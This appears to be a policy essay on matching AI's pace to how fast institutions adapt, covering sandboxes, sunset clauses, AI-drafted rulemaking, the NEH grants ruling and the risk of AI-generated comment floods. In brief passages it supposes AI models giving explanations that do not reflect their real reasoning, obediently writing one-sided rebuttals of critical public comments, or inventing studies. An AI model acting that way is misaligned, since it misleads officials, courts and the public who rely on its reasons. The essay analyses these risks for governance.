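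Kraus (2026), in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*, sees Cruz's bill as part of a wider movement to remove constraints on AI. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, an advocacy group objects that companies would get waivers automatically if an agency did not respond within 90 days, and that the White House could overrule a refusal. Cruz replies in the same article that a sandbox is "not a free pass" and that companies would still have to obey the law.

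The automatic waiver would make it harder for regulators to learn. An agency without enough staff to assess an application in 90 days probably also lacks the staff to study the trial. A waiver that can last ten years is also closer to a licence to deploy than to an experiment.

Regulatory sandboxes mostly suit particular uses of AI, such as a chatbot for teenagers or a tool that assesses borrowers, and could help regulators keep up with those uses. They would help a government much less in deciding how fast the most capable models should advance, because a small trial of a lending tool provides almost no evidence about what the next frontier model could do.

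### What a small trial can miss

Suppose a mental health chatbot seriously harms one user in 10,000, and 2,000 people use it in a sandbox. The chance that all 2,000 escape harm is 0.9999^2000, or about 82%, so the regulator has only about an 18% chance of seeing even one case. If the chatbot then goes on sale and ten million people use it, about 1,000 of them will be seriously harmed.

The trial would need about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Even then, a single case might look like bad luck, especially if the harm also happens to people who don't use chatbots. Finding no cases among 2,000 users would still make a harm rate much above one in 670 unlikely. But a rate just below that would mean nearly 15,000 victims among ten million users.

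The cap on customers limits what a regulator can learn from a sandbox, but it is also the main safeguard. A regulator that raised the cap to learn more would expose more people to a product it did not yet understand. Running a longer trial is not much easier, yet some harms appear slowly. If people take two years to become dependent on a chatbot, a six-month trial will not reveal it, however many users it has.

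Regulators can catch more of these harms by watching products after release. *MARLA* lists other sources of learning in the AI Act, including reports of serious incidents and monitoring of products on the market. If a product has ten million users, a harm that affects one in 10,000 could produce about 1,000 reports. Regulators would learn about the harm later than in a perfect trial, but they would be much more likely to learn about it at all.

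Sandboxes also attract an unusual set of firms. Companies apply if they want a regulator's attention, and the regulator selects the best prepared. The FCA's *Digital and innovation* reports that 48% of rejected applicants had not shown how they would help consumers or protect them from the risks, and 45% were not ready. Those are sensible reasons to refuse a firm, but the careless companies that cause much of the harm may never enter a sandbox, so a regulator that relies on one may think an industry is safer than it is.

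Sandboxes also involve few firms. After its agreement with ElizaChat, Utah's office made agreements on dental diagnosis and prescription refills, but three trials of such different products can't show what is typical of AI in health care. The FCA had completed 47 tests by April 2019, but they covered products as different as flight insurance and cross-border payments.

AI products also change after a trial ends. A chatbot company may replace the underlying model within months, and the new one may behave differently in the situations the regulator tested. In 2022 Upstart asked the consumer bureau to end their arrangement so it could add many new variables to its lending model without waiting for the bureau's review. A regulator could require a new test after every major change, but then it would need enough staff to keep up with the company's releases.

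Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is harder to demonstrate. The FCA's case officers help firms through licensing, and in its reports the FCA counts the investment those firms attract as a sign of success. This gives officials some reason to hope a test goes well. German regulators decided against a sandbox partly because they feared conflicts of interest. There is no direct evidence that the FCA became more lenient, and its staff also learn through close contact with firms. Having officials outside the sandbox team judge the results would reduce the risk.

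### How to measure whether regulators learn sooner

Before each test, a regulator would have to write down the question it wants to answer, what it expects to find and which results would change its mind. Otherwise it could describe almost any outcome as a lesson. It would then record the date of each step, from when the question first arose, through the start and end of the test, to when a new rule took effect or officials decided to keep the old one.

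The record should also include how many people used the product, which version they used, what went wrong and how many hours staff spent on the test. The regulator would need to keep following the product afterward, since a harm that appears a year later shows that the test missed something. In the EU, firms and authorities will have exit reports to draw on. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) argues that sharing these reports could help apply the lessons of one case to others.

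A sandbox trial usually delays the first version of a rule, so whether it saves time overall depends on how often it prevents mistakes as well as how long it takes. Suppose a trial adds nine months, and a bad rule takes three years to notice and replace. The trial then saves time on average only if it prevents a bad rule in more than a quarter of cases. A regulator that looked only at how soon it issued rules would conclude that sandboxes slow it down. If it counted only its successful tests, it would miss the delay.

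Even complete records would not show what would have happened without the sandbox. To estimate that, a regulator could list 20 questions about new products, choose ten at random for live tests in the sandbox, and study the other ten through interviews and published research. It would then compare how long it took to decide the questions in each group and how often it had to reverse a decision. Twenty questions would be enough to detect only a large difference, but several regulators could pool their results to detect smaller ones.

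If some EU countries open sandboxes in early 2027 and others in August, researchers could also compare how soon each national regulator issues guidance on the same kind of product, much as Cornelli and colleagues used the different starting dates of the FCA's groups of firms. The comparison would be imperfect, because the countries that open first probably have more capable regulators and all the regulators can copy one another's guidance. Researchers would also need records of how long each regulator took to issue guidance before it had a sandbox, so the countries would have to start collecting them now.

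## Sunset clauses and scheduled review

Rules tend to stay as they are, even after a regulator has learned more about a product. Legislators can write into a law a date by which it must be reviewed. They might then act earlier on a technology they don't yet understand, because a mistake would not last indefinitely. But legislatures have often renewed such laws with little change. In June 2026 the US Congress missed such a deadline, and a surveillance law that its leaders had been trying to keep expired.

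### Expiry dates, review duties, experiments and adjustable thresholds

A sunset clause can make a law expire automatically or make its expiry depend on a vote in the legislature (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022). Many COVID-19 laws had one, so that restrictions would last no longer than necessary. A review duty is weaker. It requires officials to evaluate a law by a certain date, but the law stays in force whatever they find. An experimental law applies for a limited time, often only in some places, so that the government can compare results before writing a general rule. An adjustable threshold is a number in a law that an agency can change without going back to the legislature.

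Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews mainly speed up the decision. Congress may do nothing for years about a problem that officials already understand, but a law with an expiry date lapses if Congress doesn't act. An expiry date can also make a law easier to pass in the first place, since some people who would block a permanent law will accept a two-year one.

### The case for temporary laws

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that the only formal difference between a temporary law and a permanent one is what happens if nobody acts. An early example of a time limit is the US Constitution's rule that army funding can last no more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton argued that this would oblige legislators to reconsider the army regularly and give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

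A temporary law needs a second round of votes, but it may take little more effort overall. Suppose a permanent law takes 100 units of political effort to pass and five a year to defend against repeal. A three-year version takes 60 to pass, 60 to renew and only two a year to defend, because opponents can wait for it to expire. Over six years, the permanent law takes 130 units and the temporary one 132. But the temporary law needs 40 fewer units at the start, so it may pass when the permanent one would not.

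Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that when the first decision is likely to be wrong, deciding in stages lets legislators use what they have learned since. Investors in start-ups do something similar when they release money in instalments. People also tend to overreact to new and vivid dangers, and a temporary law gives the alarm time to fade. Companies that know more than legislators have a reason to be honest, because they will have to deal with the same legislators again. If the first decision was right, though, renewal takes effort and gives opponents a chance to end a good law. Gersen also warns that legislators may examine a law less carefully because it is temporary.

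Ranchordás (2015) responds to the objection that people can't plan around laws that keep expiring. She argues in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society, and that this gives people more certainty in the long run. She is more critical of how governments run experiments, arguing in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021) that poor design limits what they can show about a rule's effects. For some technologies, she thinks regulators should wait for better information before issuing even a temporary rule.

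### Lobbying at every renewal

*Lasting Legislation* (Kysar, 2011) recommends a presumption against expiry dates. Legislators can end a temporary law by doing nothing, whereas repealing a permanent one means passing a new law. They can therefore threaten to let a temporary law lapse, and groups that benefit from it have to win them over again before each deadline. One lobbyist said he would promise to fight for a permanent tax break and then get a one-year extension, after which "your client thinks you're a hero". A member of Congress said "I'd lose all my friends!" when asked why such tax breaks were not permanent.

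These examples come from tax breaks, whose beneficiaries want renewal. A rule that makes AI companies test their models imposes costs on them, so at each deadline they would probably lobby for it to lapse or be weakened.

Kysar also doubts that legislators learn much from temporary laws. They may ignore new evidence, and the evidence may mislead them. If a rule could disappear in two years, a company may decide against an expensive redesign to comply with it, and the rule will then look ineffective. Renewals also take up legislators' time. In one study she cites, expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56% of committee chairs.

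Kysar notes that Congress can always amend a permanent law that turns out to be wrong. In 2008, for example, it removed a statutory ban on travel to the US by foreigners with HIV. But Congress had passed that ban in 1993, and 15 years would be far too long to wait to correct a rule about AI. Kysar accepts that her presumption is weaker for emergencies and experiments. Many early AI laws would count as one or the other, so she and Gersen may not disagree much about AI.

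### Surveillance powers and state agencies

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target, including their messages to and from Americans. Congress passed it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Critics wanted agencies to get a warrant before searching the collection for Americans' messages, but that proposal failed in the House on a tied vote in 2024.

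Congress passed two short extensions of Section 702 in spring 2026. Its leaders repeatedly tried to renew the law unchanged, with no amendments allowed, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*, which supports a warrant requirement. On 11 June the House rejected another extension, and the law was about to lapse for the first time, according to EPIC, a privacy group. Section 702 expired the next day.

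The surveillance did not stop, and it can continue until 17 March 2027, because a transition clause keeps existing court orders in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). In November, senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress met, while Senator Ron Wyden held out for reform (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

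The expiry dates made Congress debate surveillance, which it might have avoided under a permanent law. After 18 years, though, the argument over warrants was still unresolved. A missed deadline can also move the decision out of Congress. Shortly before the lapse, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

US states have tried putting expiry dates on whole agencies, which would close unless legislators reviewed and renewed them. Colorado passed one of the first such laws in 1976, and about half the states followed. The reviews created a lot of work for agencies and committees, and Gersen cites the judge Guido Calabresi's view that they got rid of only trivial regulations. Research on the laws' effects is mixed, and several states later repealed or replaced them, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects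 of Sunset Laws*. Texas still reviews most of its agencies, typically every 12 years.

### The April 2025 order on energy rules

On 9 April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to attach expiry dates to many of their energy regulations. Under the order, each of these rules expires on its date unless the agency extends it. The agency can extend a rule for up to five years at a time, but must first invite comments on the rule's costs and benefits.

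The Energy Department tried to do this with a "direct final rule", a quick procedure for changes that an agency expects nobody to oppose. On 29 May 2026 it announced that 21 parts of its regulations would expire after a year, including procedures for handling research misconduct and protections for contractors' employees. People opposed the measure, and one commenter pointed out that the rules would expire even if the department never held the reviews it had promised. The department withdrew the measure on 9 July, four days before it would have taken effect, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal is still going through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking.

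The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) got further. Its expiry dates took effect on 5 December 2025, except for one provision that it later rescinded after an objection. The rules were to expire a year later unless FERC extended them. FERC had read the order's exceptions broadly and left out rules it considered necessary for its legal duties. This cut the list from potentially hundreds to 53, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *In Response to Executive Order, FERC Phases Out 53 Regulations* (2025).

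That was a prudent way to protect important rules. But FERC was already calling the 53 rules "outdated and unnecessary" when it set their expiry dates, so its experience can't show whether an expiry date makes an agency reconsider a rule it wants to keep.

### Review dates in AI laws

Utah's AI Policy Act, which created the office behind the state's chatbot agreements, took effect in May 2024 and was set to expire a year later. In 2025 legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed its requirement that businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI. This is roughly how a sunset clause is supposed to work, though legislators could have amended the Act without a deadline. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would also expire, but only after 12 years.

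The EU's AI Act relies on review duties. As adopted in 2024, it requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

The Act also lets the Commission change the threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to need stricter oversight, currently 10^25 calculations in training. A change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months (or six, if either asks for more time). California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives officials less power. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

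Officials who can change the threshold quickly still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every year, a model that took 10^25 calculations to train in 2024 could be matched with a quarter of that in 2026, and the presumption wouldn't apply to the newer model. The Commission can add other indicators, but it has to work out which ones matter.

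Deadlines can make legislators act quickly without making them regulate sooner. The EU's rules for high-risk AI were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed many of them to December 2027. That law took effect eight months after the Commission proposed it and six days before the rules were due to start.

### Forty rules and fifteen reviews

Suppose a capability relevant to a rule doubles every six months. If the rule lasts five years, the capability will have doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its original level, before anyone has to reconsider the rule. With a one-year rule, it will have doubled twice, to four times its original level.

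An office with 40 one-year rules has to do 40 reviews a year. If it has the staff to do 15 properly, it must let the other 25 rules lapse or renew them unread. If it took the rules in turn, each would get a proper review only about every 32 months, by which time the capability would have grown about 40-fold. The one-year expiry date would then mislead people about how closely the rules were being reviewed.

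The office could instead give its rules terms of different lengths. It could review the ten that depend most on AI's capabilities every year and the other 30 every six years, for a total of 15 reviews a year. Choosing the ten would be difficult, and the choice may need to change as the technology does.

AI could help with the reviews, and some tools already scan for obsolete rules. Suppose a review takes 200 hours, half for gathering evidence and half for hearing from the people affected and reaching a decision. If AI gathered all the evidence instantly, the same staff could do 30 reviews a year instead of 15, still ten fewer than the 40 due.

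Staff would then be tempted to let AI do the rest. A model could write 40 renewal notices in an afternoon, and each would look like the result of a careful review. Without AI, an official who renews a rule without reading it at least leaves a thin file that a court or journalist might notice. To check the model's work, staff could fully review five randomly chosen rules that it had recommended renewing. If they would have changed two of the five, they should distrust the other recommendations. But five full reviews would use a third of the office's original capacity and would reliably reveal only frequent mistakes.

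AI may be more useful for choosing what to review. A model could read incident reports and test results every week and alert staff when the facts behind a rule had changed. The office could review rules as needed and keep fixed review dates in case the model missed something.

### What happens if nobody acts

An expiry date helps those who want the law to end. Under the US Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators can block a renewal that 59 support. The expiry of a law that gives the government a power, such as Section 702, restores older limits on the government, but the expiry of a law that protects people removes that protection, even if most legislators wanted to keep it.

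In 2019, Texas nearly let its plumbing law expire by accident. Legislators disagreed about which agency should license plumbers, and the bill to renew the law failed. The governor kept the licensing board going by executive order.

A limit on AI would face the same risk. If Congress capped the growth of capabilities for two years and then deadlocked, the cap would end and AI could advance faster because Congress had been slow, which is the opposite of the pacing rule's purpose. Sunset clauses are therefore better suited to exemptions, such as a firm's temporary waiver in a sandbox, than to protections. An exempted firm has a strong reason to ask for a decision before the exemption expires, and if nobody answers, the ordinary rules apply again.

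Legislators can also force a decision without threatening to end the law. A bill that Senator Edward Kennedy introduced in 1979 would have had the president send Congress recommendations about groups of regulatory agencies on a fixed schedule. If the committees did not act within a year, the proposals would have gone automatically to a vote in each chamber. Congress never adopted a general scheme like this. For AI, such a scheme would prevent a committee from blocking a vote by doing nothing. An outdated limit would still remain in force until a majority agreed on a replacement, which could be harmful if the limit measured the wrong thing.

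## Whether faster decisions keep their legitimacy

Expiry dates and forced votes make legislators decide sooner, but people may still reject a decision if they think the wrong body made it or that nobody listened to them. AI can write an agency's reasons, the public's objections and the agency's replies, so a procedure can look complete when hardly anyone took part in it. US law requires officials to give their real reasons and to consider what the public tells them, but courts can't easily enforce those duties without knowing how officials used AI.

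### Reasons to accept a decision, and acceptance

Lawyers and philosophers often treat legitimacy as a standard that a decision meets if officials give reasons, let the people affected take part, answer for the result and allow challenges. Sociologists ask instead whether people believe that those in power use it rightfully. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes the sociological view, though he expects reasons, participation and review to help produce that belief.

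The public can accept a decision that does not meet the standard. Abiri cites a study in which respondents in China considered policies, including censorship, more legitimate when the government gave them legal form, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. He calls outward forms such as published rules, consistent application and professional routines "thin legality". Under "thick legality", a political community makes the rules, is given reasons it can understand and can contest the results. A language model can supply an agency with thin legality on any scale, for example by writing a courteous, well-organised letter to every person the agency refuses.

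Good results don't guarantee acceptance either. Abiri notes that social media companies gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public asked why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. A government that used AI to choose a sensible limit on AI could face the same complaint.

Abiri proposes that governments make AI rules through bodies that people already recognise as entitled to make them, explain the rules in familiar forms, and guarantee impartial review of decisions. He supports this with research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them and act neutrally. He doesn't test the proposals, and he warns that they would become empty ceremony if appeals never changed anything.

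### Which steps need time

Some of these protections work better when they are fast. Abiri wants appeals to have short, published deadlines, and he doesn't want an authority's silence to count as a refusal. If AI helped a tribunal cut its waiting time from a year to a month, people could contest decisions more easily. But people also need rules to stay the same long enough to learn them. An agency that revised a rule every month because redrafting had become easy would make the rule harder to follow and to challenge.

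Slow procedures can reduce a government's legitimacy. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, gives the example of the US limit on fine particles in the air. The government took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and published a 200-page explanation, although the statute requires only a "concise general statement". Software could group the duplicate comments in hours, but people would still need time to argue about how large a safety margin the public should have.

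Corcoran (2023), in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, lists four purposes of comment procedures, including accuracy and accountability. For accuracy, it matters whether officials think about the comments, and the law has long treated a written reply as a sign that they did. Aida, in *Ticking the Boxes*, argues that a reply is no longer such a sign when a model can write it. An official who has to explain why an objection is wrong may discover that it is right. If a model writes the explanation, the agency could answer more comments in more detail than ever before without anyone there reading even the best ones in full.

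Critics of the procedure reply that officials are often too attached to a proposal by then to change their minds. Aida grants this may be true but thinks AI would make the problem worse. She also points out that if AI makes the paperwork easy, reformers lose their best argument for abolishing the useless parts, so the whole procedure might survive with less thought behind it.

### What American courts ask of a rule

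American law turns some of these standards into tests that judges can apply. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis consider how rules written with AI would do under those tests.

The broadest test courts apply to a rule is whether it is "arbitrary and capricious". Judges ask whether the agency reasoned properly, not whether they would have chosen the same rule. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that a rule typically fails if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to count as expertise. A model could cause any of these failures, for instance by overlooking a study in a long file or inventing one.

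An agency must also answer significant comments, roughly those that would change the rule if they were right. Staff may summarise comments for the official who decides, but a federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed" summaries may breach the duty to consider the comments. An AI model that leaves out rare but important objections could produce such a summary.

An agency's stated reasons must be its real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back a plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the official reason, enforcing voting rights law, appeared contrived. An agency that chose a policy first and then had a model write a justification would run the same risk.

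Ascher and Lewis add that an agency relying on a language model would have to explain how it chose, prompted and checked the model, as agencies already do for mathematical models. DOGE's deregulation plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal, and Ascher and Lewis doubt that such a review would satisfy a court. They call their analysis provisional. A rule that officials barely read is easy to judge, but what the law requires is less clear when people do most of the work with AI's help.

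Dooling takes a stricter view in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*. She argues that officials who owe the public reasons may not let lobbyists, contractors or machines write them, even if the officials edit the text afterwards, because busy people tend to accept a draft's framing. Her standard would rule out the Transportation Department's plan to have Gemini write most of a rule, as well as some of the work agencies already give to contractors.

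Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). In the earlier hypothetical example, AI cut the time to make a rule from 48 months to 31. If a court struck the rule down and the agency started again, the two attempts would take 62 months in total. Even if courts upheld every rule written by hand, AI would still save time on average unless they struck down more than about 55% of the agency's AI-assisted rules. An agency interested only in speed might therefore accept many defeats in court, leaving people to live under unlawful rules until the judgments came.

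### The humanities grants ruling

The main court ruling so far on a decision made with AI concerns grants, not a regulation. In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to help find projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. The endowment awards grants much more slowly. Expert panels review each proposal, staff make a recommendation, and a council advises the chair, who decides.

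In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection (McMahon, 2026). She also held that the DOGE officials who chose which grants to end had no statutory authority to do so. She permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*.

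Officials using ChatGPT had labelled an anthology of Holocaust fiction by Soviet Jewish writers as "DEI", according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting of projects by viewpoint. Judge McMahon rejected this argument because ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". In *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, the law firm Feldesman considers the ruling an important precedent, although a district court's decision doesn't bind other judges.

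The government's argument illustrates what Schmitz and Bryson (2025) call an "ethics sink", an arrangement in which responsibility disappears between officials and software. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, they argue that ethics sinks result from choices in the design of the technology and the institution, so governments can avoid them. Judges can help by holding officials responsible for the tools they choose, as McMahon did.

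McMahon's ruling gives less guidance on regulations written with AI. Officials who chose the same grants to cancel without AI, for the same reasons, would have violated the same rights and lacked the same authority. The plaintiffs also argued that the cancellations were arbitrary and capricious, but McMahon did not give that as a reason for her decision.

The plaintiffs also had evidence that opponents of a regulation rarely get. The leading DOGE staff admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT, and McMahon could read emails and spreadsheets from the time. When someone challenges a regulation, judges normally look only at the file the agency compiled.

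### Why undisclosed AI use escapes challenge

Dooling examines this lack of evidence in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). To challenge an agency for misusing AI, opponents must know which rules it wrote with AI, but agencies don't acknowledge using it on particular rules, and readers often can't tell from the text. Under the "presumption of regularity", courts also assume that officials did their work properly unless someone shows otherwise. Opponents need evidence to overcome this presumption, which itself makes that evidence harder to get.

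Mistakes sometimes reveal the use of AI, as the missing articles appear to have done in the case about teenage pregnancy grants. Such clues will probably become rarer as models improve. A rule with accurate citations and a made-up rationale would be much harder to challenge.

Newhouse (2026) reported in July, in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, that concern about this is growing as agencies adopt AI tools. According to SEJ, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative model to classify each commenter as supporting a proposal, opposing it or neutral. A tally of support and opposition doesn't show which objections officials have to answer.

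Aida wants agencies to disclose when they use AI to handle comments, and perhaps which models and prompts. Prompts could be especially revealing, because an agency could instruct a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A junior official given that order might begin to doubt it while writing, but Aida expects a model to comply. Publishing the prompt would take minutes and let a judge see that the agency had decided in advance.

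The Administrative Procedure Act arguably entitles people to learn how an agency used AI in a particular rulemaking, according to a post on Notice & Comment, a law blog. Another post there argues that courts also need to know how developers trained the model, in case it learned to rely on factors that the law forbids, but that federal procurement rules are a major barrier to finding out. The campaign group Public Citizen cites official advice that agencies might make their AI systems more transparent to give them legitimacy. That advice leaves the choice to the agencies, which have less reason to follow it the more they have to hide.

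### Letting AI propose a risk threshold

Governments may eventually want AI to do more than write up their decisions, since some decisions about AI could become too technical for people to make alone. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares delegating such decisions to AI with Congress giving power to an expert agency. Congress knows less than the agency and can't be sure the agency shares its aims, so the law limits what the agency may do and lets others check it.

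Caputo suggests similar conditions for AI. People should delegate only specific tasks, with clear guidance about the aim, and keep some decisions for themselves. The AI should follow a set process and give its true reasons. It should also have to consider and respond to what the public says. An accountable person may need to approve important decisions.

Caputo's main example is the threshold at which a developer must test a model comprehensively for dangers. To apply his conditions, officials might tell an AI system to find a threshold that covers every model able to give serious help with a biological attack and excludes those that clearly can't. The system would study test results, propose a threshold and explain it. Outsiders would comment, the system would respond, and a named official would accept or reject the proposal. Caputo thinks such delegation could be reasonable, but he suggests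 that people might need to set thresholds for the most critical risks themselves, or closely direct any AI that sets them.

The official's approval may be weaker evidence for the threshold than it appears. If the system has compared 500 studies over a weekend and she has one afternoon, she can examine perhaps five of them and check that the threshold fits her instructions. The public would know whom to blame for a bad threshold, but to be confident that it was right, she would need more time, or a second team to test the system on questions with known answers.

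It may also be hard to know whether the AI has given its true reasons, because a model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that researchers who study the inner workings of models will eventually be able to check. People might then know more about an AI's reasons than they can ever know about a human official's. He describes the framework as preliminary.

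### Caputo and Broughel on scrutiny

By 2026 Caputo was arguing that AI could make government easier to oversee. He describes a "capability-accountability trap" that goes back to the federal railway commission of 1887. Governments need experts to regulate complex technology, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to understand what the experts are doing. AI could help them follow the experts' work. For example, a citizen could ask a model which assumptions a 200-page explanation depends on and what would follow if one were wrong.

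He proposes three legal changes to support this. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they used, recording its purpose, versions and test results. If an update changed how a rule worked in practice, the agency would have to follow the same procedure as for amending the rule. Judges would defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI. One audit could cover thousands of decisions, so oversight would not have to slow each one. But an audit of a system's general accuracy wouldn't show whether officials had given their real reasons for a particular rule.

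In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026), an economist who studies regulation, makes the broader objection that Caputo considers what agencies can do but neglects what officials want to do. If officials settle policy privately and write the public reasons afterwards, better tools will give them better-looking justifications for the same decisions. Broughel argues that Caputo assumes "the reasoning an agency displays formally is the reasoning it actually used".

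In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thinks AI might help create those incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine agencies' decisions. An agency that expects outsiders to check all its calculations has a reason to get them right.

Caputo's reply works best for errors that outsiders can find in published documents. If an agency says a rule will cost $10 million and the figure in a study in its own file is $100 million, a critic could use AI to find the contradiction in minutes, but not to find a private conversation that nobody recorded. In the humanities case, emails and sworn testimony showed how officials had made the decision. Outsiders therefore need legal access to an agency's records as well as AI to read them. Broughel's point about incentives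 also applies to Congress and the courts, which would have to want to use what outsiders found.

### Comments that cost nothing to write

Broughel also worries that AI will make public comments less useful to agencies. Comments do seem to matter now, since almost all of the 52 federal programme offices that Congress's audit office surveyed said comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. Writing a detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so a good one suggested that its author knew the subject and had something at stake, which agencies can't observe directly. If anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment with little effort, agencies can no longer infer much about the author from its polish.

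He compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Used-car buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons"), so they offer an average price. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality falls, buyers offer even less, and more of the better cars leave the market. In Broughel's version, officials who can't tell informed comments from empty ones may discount them all. Informed people then stop making the effort, and the remaining comments deserve even less attention.

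Say an agency receives 300 detailed comments, of which 100 are useful. At half an hour each, staff can read them all in 150 hours. If AI adds 9,700 polished but empty comments, reading everything would take 5,000 hours, and only one comment in 100 would be useful. An engineer who knows this may decide not to spend a week writing a careful comment.

Agencies received large numbers of fabricated comments even before generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fabricated. Officials who use simulated respondents at least know that the answers come from a model, but fabricated comments are presented as coming from real people.

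AI might also help agencies cope with the flood of comments, which supports Caputo's side of the argument. If a sorting tool kept 90 of the 100 useful comments in the example and wrongly kept 2% of the other 9,900, staff would have 288 to read. Nearly a third of those would be useful, almost the same proportion as before. But ten useful comments would go unread, and people who wanted to flood the agency could use AI to rewrite their comments until they passed the filter.

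AI writing tools could also bring in people who previously had no way to take part. The largest regulated companies have long dominated the process, as Broughel acknowledges, partly because they have the money to overwhelm an agency with technical material. A nurse who has seen an AI system give dangerous advice might now be able to submit a clear account without a lawyer. If the agency ignored everything that looked AI-written, it would lose her evidence too.

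Agencies could instead ask for things that are still hard to fake, such as original test data or a named expert who will answer questions at a hearing. Checking data and holding hearings would take longer than reading comments. Large companies would find it easiest to send an expert, and the agency might have to telephone the nurse to hear from her.

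## The argument that a faster institution loosens its own limit

When AI writes an agency's comments and then sorts them, the agency handles far more text without necessarily knowing more. Under a pacing rule, this could affect AI itself. A government that mistook the extra text for faster adaptation would let AI advance faster, and more capable AI would produce still more text. The circularity worry is that the rule would loosen itself in this way. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

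1. The permitted pace of AI rises with the measured adaptation speed of institutions.
2. AI raises that measure.
3. AI raises institutions' output more than their judgement or legitimacy.
4. The rule therefore comes to permit AI that advances faster than institutions can judge it.

The conclusion follows if the measure mostly reflects output. If it reflected judgement instead, it would rise only when judgement improved, and the rule would work as its supporters intend.

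### Whether the permitted pace would follow the measure

No government has a pacing rule, so the argument is still hypothetical. On 29 September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for safety controls and audits. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, as Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Some proposals would prevent a slow institution from slowing AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) discusses a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore make evaluations less thorough without delaying releases.

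Several of the limits that Lifland and colleagues propose also don't depend on how fast institutions work. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. Another would bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after they finish training it.

Even without a formal rule, AI's pace could depend on an institution's speed. If the approvals that the MONITOR Act would require took six months each, a developer that applied for one at a time could release two models a year. If AI cut the wait to two months, the developer could release six, even if the reviewers were no better at judging them.

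Politicians could also conclude on their own that faster agencies make faster AI development acceptable. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* argues that democratic processes, not any single lab or company, should determine the pace of AI. Legislators making that decision would want evidence that the country could cope. A claim that agencies now draft rules in 30 days would be easy to quote, and few legislators would have time to ask what happened to the rules afterwards.

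### What AI does to the measure

AI would certainly raise the total if the government counted draft rules or analysed consultations. Consult, for example, sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours. AI might barely change the result if the government instead measured the time from the start of a harm to a working correction, and nobody has yet shown that AI shortens that time.

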